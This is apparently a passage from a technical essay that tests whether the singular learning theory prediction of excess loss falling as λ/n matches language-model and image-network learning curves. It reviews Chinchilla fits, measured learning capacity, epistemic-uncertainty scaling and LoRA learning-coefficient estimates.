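Cagnetta and colleagues explain their exponents with thresholds similar to those in the quadratic model. A correlation between tokens becomes detectable only when it exceeds the sampling noise, which falls as n^(−1/2), so correlations over longer distances become detectable with more data. In TinyStories, doubling the usable distance takes about 3.4 times as much data. The loss then follows the entropy of the next token given that much context, which also declines as a power of the distance. Once a short-range pattern was detectable, the networks learned it faster than the overall curve suggests. The overall error stays high because there is always another, weaker pattern to learn. The usable distance reached only a few tens of tokens in the experiments, so it is uncertain whether the same law holds for the largest models.

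The random walks are a useful control because the target is finite. A walker moves between about 8,000 nodes along about 50,000 edges, and the network predicts the next node. Counting the moves gives an error that falls as 1/n. The transformers' error fell only as n^(−0.75), although the graph has no hierarchy of ever weaker patterns. Some of the slowness must therefore come from the networks or their training rather than from the data.

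### An error too large for any λ

The size of the error is even harder to reconcile with the formula than its slope. For a model with a billion parameters and 22.6 billion tokens, the best ratio according to the Chinchilla fit, the fitted error 2,144/n^0.367 is 0.34 nats per token. This is about 15 times the largest value the formula allows, because λ is at most d/2 under a prior that is positive on the best parameters, so λ/n is at most 0.022 nats.

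Dependence between tokens does not remove the discrepancy. If documents are treated as the independent examples, the formula gives an error per document of λ divided by the number of documents. Dividing this by the document's length gives an error per token of λ divided by the total number of tokens, as before.

A Bayesian learner could exceed the bound for a while, because λ(n) can be larger than d/2 at finite n. The exact bounds from earlier sections limit how long this can last. If the prior is uniform over all settings of the weights at 16-bit precision, the learner's total excess loss over the best such network is at most 16 log 2 = 11.1 nats per parameter, for any amount of data. At 1,900 tokens per parameter, the average excess is therefore at most 0.006 nats per token. Extrapolating the Chinchilla fit to that ratio gives an average excess of 0.105 nats per token for a billion-parameter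 model.

The extrapolation may be wrong, since the joint formula describes the Chinchilla runs less accurately than separate fits for each model size. But a factor-of-18 discrepancy suggests that the curves mostly reflect how efficiently gradient descent uses data. If so, they show that λ/n describes ordinary language-model training poorly, but they don't test what the posterior would do.

### Floors, training time and model size

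The floor is usually fitted, and the exponent depends heavily on it. Barkeshli and colleagues find that leaving it out can reduce an estimated exponent by more than half. Their lowest estimate of the entropy of the web text is 3.18 nats per token. If the loss is 1 nat above that floor and the excess falls as n^(−0.5), the total loss falls only as n^(−0.12). Cagnetta and colleagues plot the total loss, which may explain part of the gap between their exponents and the others.

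Fitting the floor can also make a curve appear to follow the asymptotic λ/n law when it does not. Suppose the excess starts at 0.3 nats and falls as n^(−0.5). Over two doublings of the data, floor + λ/n fits these values to within about 0.006 nats, with a floor that is 0.11 nats too high. The Chinchilla runs scatter by about 0.009 nats around the fits for single model sizes, and a few runs with that much noise could not distinguish the two laws. Over four doublings, the typical mismatch grows to 0.014 nats. A convincing test therefore needs at least four doublings at a fixed model size, and preferably more.

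In most language-model training, each token appears only once, so more data also means more training steps. *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (2026) derives a loss that falls as the inverse cube root of training time when the correct outputs are sharply peaked, whatever the details of the dataset. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) assigns the exponents between 0.14 and 0.19 to early training and the one-third law to a later stage. The joint Chinchilla exponent, 0.37, is not far from one third. A single-pass curve cannot show whether the loss falls because of more data or longer training, but training on a fixed dataset for different lengths of time could separate the two explanations.

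*Non-Equilibrium Model Selection via Finite-Time Thermodynamics* (2026) replaces λ with an effective coefficient that depends on the algorithm, the training time and the temperature schedule. This coefficient may describe trained networks better, but it no longer follows from the model's geometry alone.

In many published curves, model size also grows with the data. Watanabe's theorem does not predict the shape of such a curve, because each point belongs to a different model with its own λ and loss floor. If λ were proportional to the parameter count d and every model had 20 tokens per parameter, λ/n would be the same for every model, and the loss would fall only because the floors were lower.

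### Measured learning capacity

In a 2023 study, Chen and colleagues tried to measure an effective coefficient directly. They estimated the learning capacity, which is n² times the rate at which the test loss falls with each added example, for several small networks. For image classification, they used 14 sample sizes from 200 to 50,000. At each size, they drew four random subsets, divided each into five parts for cross-validation, and trained five networks per part, for a total of 100 networks per sample size. Differentiating the losses directly would have amplified the noise, so they fitted a smooth curve first.

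| Network and data | Weights | Capacity at the largest n | Share of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, MNIST digits | 78,902 | 609 ± 560 | 0.8% |
| LeNet, MNIST digits | 43,746 | 231 ± 204 | 0.5% |
| AllCNN, CIFAR-10 | 262,238 | 4,571 ± 1,700 | 1.7% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 298,542 | 5,805 ± 1,145 | 1.9% |
| LSTM, WikiText-2 | 13,962,014 | 14,762 ± 2,345 | 0.1% |

The capacity levelled off at very small and very large n for most networks, though not at large n for AllCNN or the LSTM. At small n, different architectures trained on the same data had the same capacity. The capacity also depended on the task. For data from a random teacher network whose input variances decayed exponentially, making the decay ten times steeper reduced the capacity from 870 to 112. This is close to the tenfold reduction in the exponential model, where λ(n) is about (log n)/(2c).

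The asymptotic formula predicts a plateau at large n, but this plateau is weak evidence for it because the fitted curve was a sigmoid, which levels off at both ends by construction. Polynomial fits gave similar capacities, which strengthens the evidence somewhat. Chen and colleagues also tried sampling the weights with Langevin dynamics, which is closer to Bayesian learning than training separate networks is. The capacities were much larger, and on CIFAR-10 they did not level off at large n.

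The test losses are another reason for doubt. If the capacity stayed at 5,805 from 50,000 images onward, unlimited data could lower the Wide ResNet's loss by only 5,805/50,000 = 0.12 nats, from 0.43 to 0.31. That limit seems too high for pictures that people can nearly always label correctly. If the true limit is lower, the capacity must rise again at some larger n. This argument is not conclusive, because overconfidence also raises the loss of a single trained network, and averaging over a posterior would reduce that effect.

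The LSTM's capacity was probably fitted with the sample size counted in rows of text instead of tokens, which would make it too low to compare with the number of weights. At the stated sample size of two million tokens, a capacity of 14,762 would mean that doubling the data lowers the loss by only 0.004 nats per token. However, the training subsets consisted of up to 40,000 rows of text. If the fit counted rows, doubling the data lowers the loss by about 0.18 nats, which is far more plausible. Converted to tokens, the capacity would be about 740,000, or 5 per cent of the number of weights. This is 50 times the figure in the table but still small compared with d/2.

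The MNIST results are therefore consistent, within large errors, with an early approach to the asymptotic regime, but the CIFAR-10 and text results do not support one. In every case, the capacity at the largest sample size is a small fraction of the number of weights. Under the power-law model, however, the capacity can be that small long before λ(n) reaches its limit.

### How predictive uncertainty shrinks

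Learning curves would be easier to interpret without a fitted floor, and a Bayesian learner's epistemic uncertainty makes this possible. To compute it, one draws several networks from the posterior, averages their predictions, and subtracts the average entropy of the individual predictions from the entropy of the averaged prediction. The result is large when the networks disagree. If the truth is drawn from the prior, this uncertainty equals, on average, the test error above the entropy floor for every n and d. It should therefore fall as λ/n in the asymptotic regime.

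Rosso and colleagues measured uncertainty in residual networks and vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a low-resolution version of ImageNet. They approximated the posterior by several methods, including random dropout of units, separately trained ensembles, and sampling only the first one or two layers. The uncertainty generally followed a power law in the sample size n, but the exponents varied unpredictably with the architecture and training settings. This variation could come from the networks or from the approximations to the posterior.

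These exponents are limited evidence for two reasons. In many of the CIFAR experiments, n ranged only from a quarter of the training set to all of it. The training methods can also differ greatly from Bayesian learning. When Rosso and colleagues combined dropout with an optimizer that seeks flat minima, epistemic uncertainty increased with more data. Under an exact posterior, it cannot increase on average if the truth is drawn from the prior. The experiments therefore show that the networks are not in a simple 1/n regime in practice, but they do not test whether the exact posterior has reached one.

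Rosso and colleagues trained a much smaller network, with about 250 weights, to separate two crescent-shaped groups of points, using between 5 and 500 examples. They approximated the network as linear in its weights near the trained solution and the posterior as Gaussian. The uncertainty in the outputs did approach the 1/n trend for prior strengths that differed by a factor of a thousand. This agrees with the quadratic model, in which 1/n sets in once n has passed the thresholds. But a linearised model has only quadratic directions, so the test supports the formula for regular models and cannot detect the higher-order flatness that lowers λ in singular ones.

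By contrast, when Phi-2, a pretrained language model, was fine-tuned with LoRA, the uncertainty stayed flat across subsets of different sizes from two question datasets. This result offers no sign of a λ/n regime in fine-tuning. Rosso and colleagues attribute the flat uncertainty to the huge amount of pretraining data. Another possibility is that the prior still determined the width of the posterior, as in the quadratic model when n is far below the thresholds.

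### Estimates at more than one temperature

The most direct test for a large network is to measure the estimate λ̂ over a range of n or β. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* computes λ̂ for transformers and treats n, β and the localization strength γ as settings of the procedure. Sweeps that vary n and β over several orders of magnitude seem to be rare for transformers.

Some indirect evidence comes from work on fine-tuning. If the coefficient λ(n) is constant, the average loss in the tempered posterior is linear in 1/β, with slope proportional to λ. Ferry, Monod and Yano (2026), in *Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation*, note that the relationship need not be linear at finite n, especially for deep models, which makes existing estimators sensitive to the choice of temperatures. Their own estimator fits a local quadratic curve instead. The need for this correction counts against the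 assumption that λ(n) is constant at the usual temperatures. The correction may improve the estimate near one temperature, but a local fit cannot give a limit that lies many orders of magnitude away.

Estimates are also harder to interpret while a network is still training. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* analyses a loss that is linear near the chosen weights, with gradient g and no curvature. The usual estimate λ̂ is then −(nβ)²|g|²/γ, and the variance estimate is (nβ)²|g|²/γ. Both quadruple in size when nβ doubles, so a rising variance estimate may show only that training has not converged. In the paper's experiments with small MNIST networks, noise from evaluating the loss on random batches accounted for 77.5 per cent of the uncorrected variance at epoch 40. After correction, the variance estimate fell during early training and rose later in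 19 of 20 combinations of training run and localization width. These measurements follow a network through training at a fixed resolution, so they do not test the asymptotic regime.

LoRA may be the best place to look for a plateau in a transformer, because the theory gives definite values for the coefficient λ. Ferry and colleagues approximate the pretrained network as linear in the update and show that λ then depends on a covariance matrix built from the inputs to the adapted layer and the sensitivity of the network's output to that layer. If this matrix has nonzero variance in every relevant direction, the exact formula for two-layer linear networks applies. For a rank-8 update to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, the formula gives λ = 32,736 if the ideal update has rank 8 and 16,376 if no update is needed, compared with 32,768 for half the parameter count.

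λ can be lower if some relevant directions are invisible, and it can even depend on a solution whose rank differs from that of the ideal update. But this requires exact zeros, because even a faintly visible direction counts fully towards λ. In experiments on small fully connected networks and transformers, Ferry and colleagues found that the covariance differed strongly between layers, and that a degenerate matrix did not necessarily make any of the directions relevant to LoRA invisible. A sweep over n and β in one layer could show whether λ̂ settles near the predicted value, levels off below it or keeps rising.
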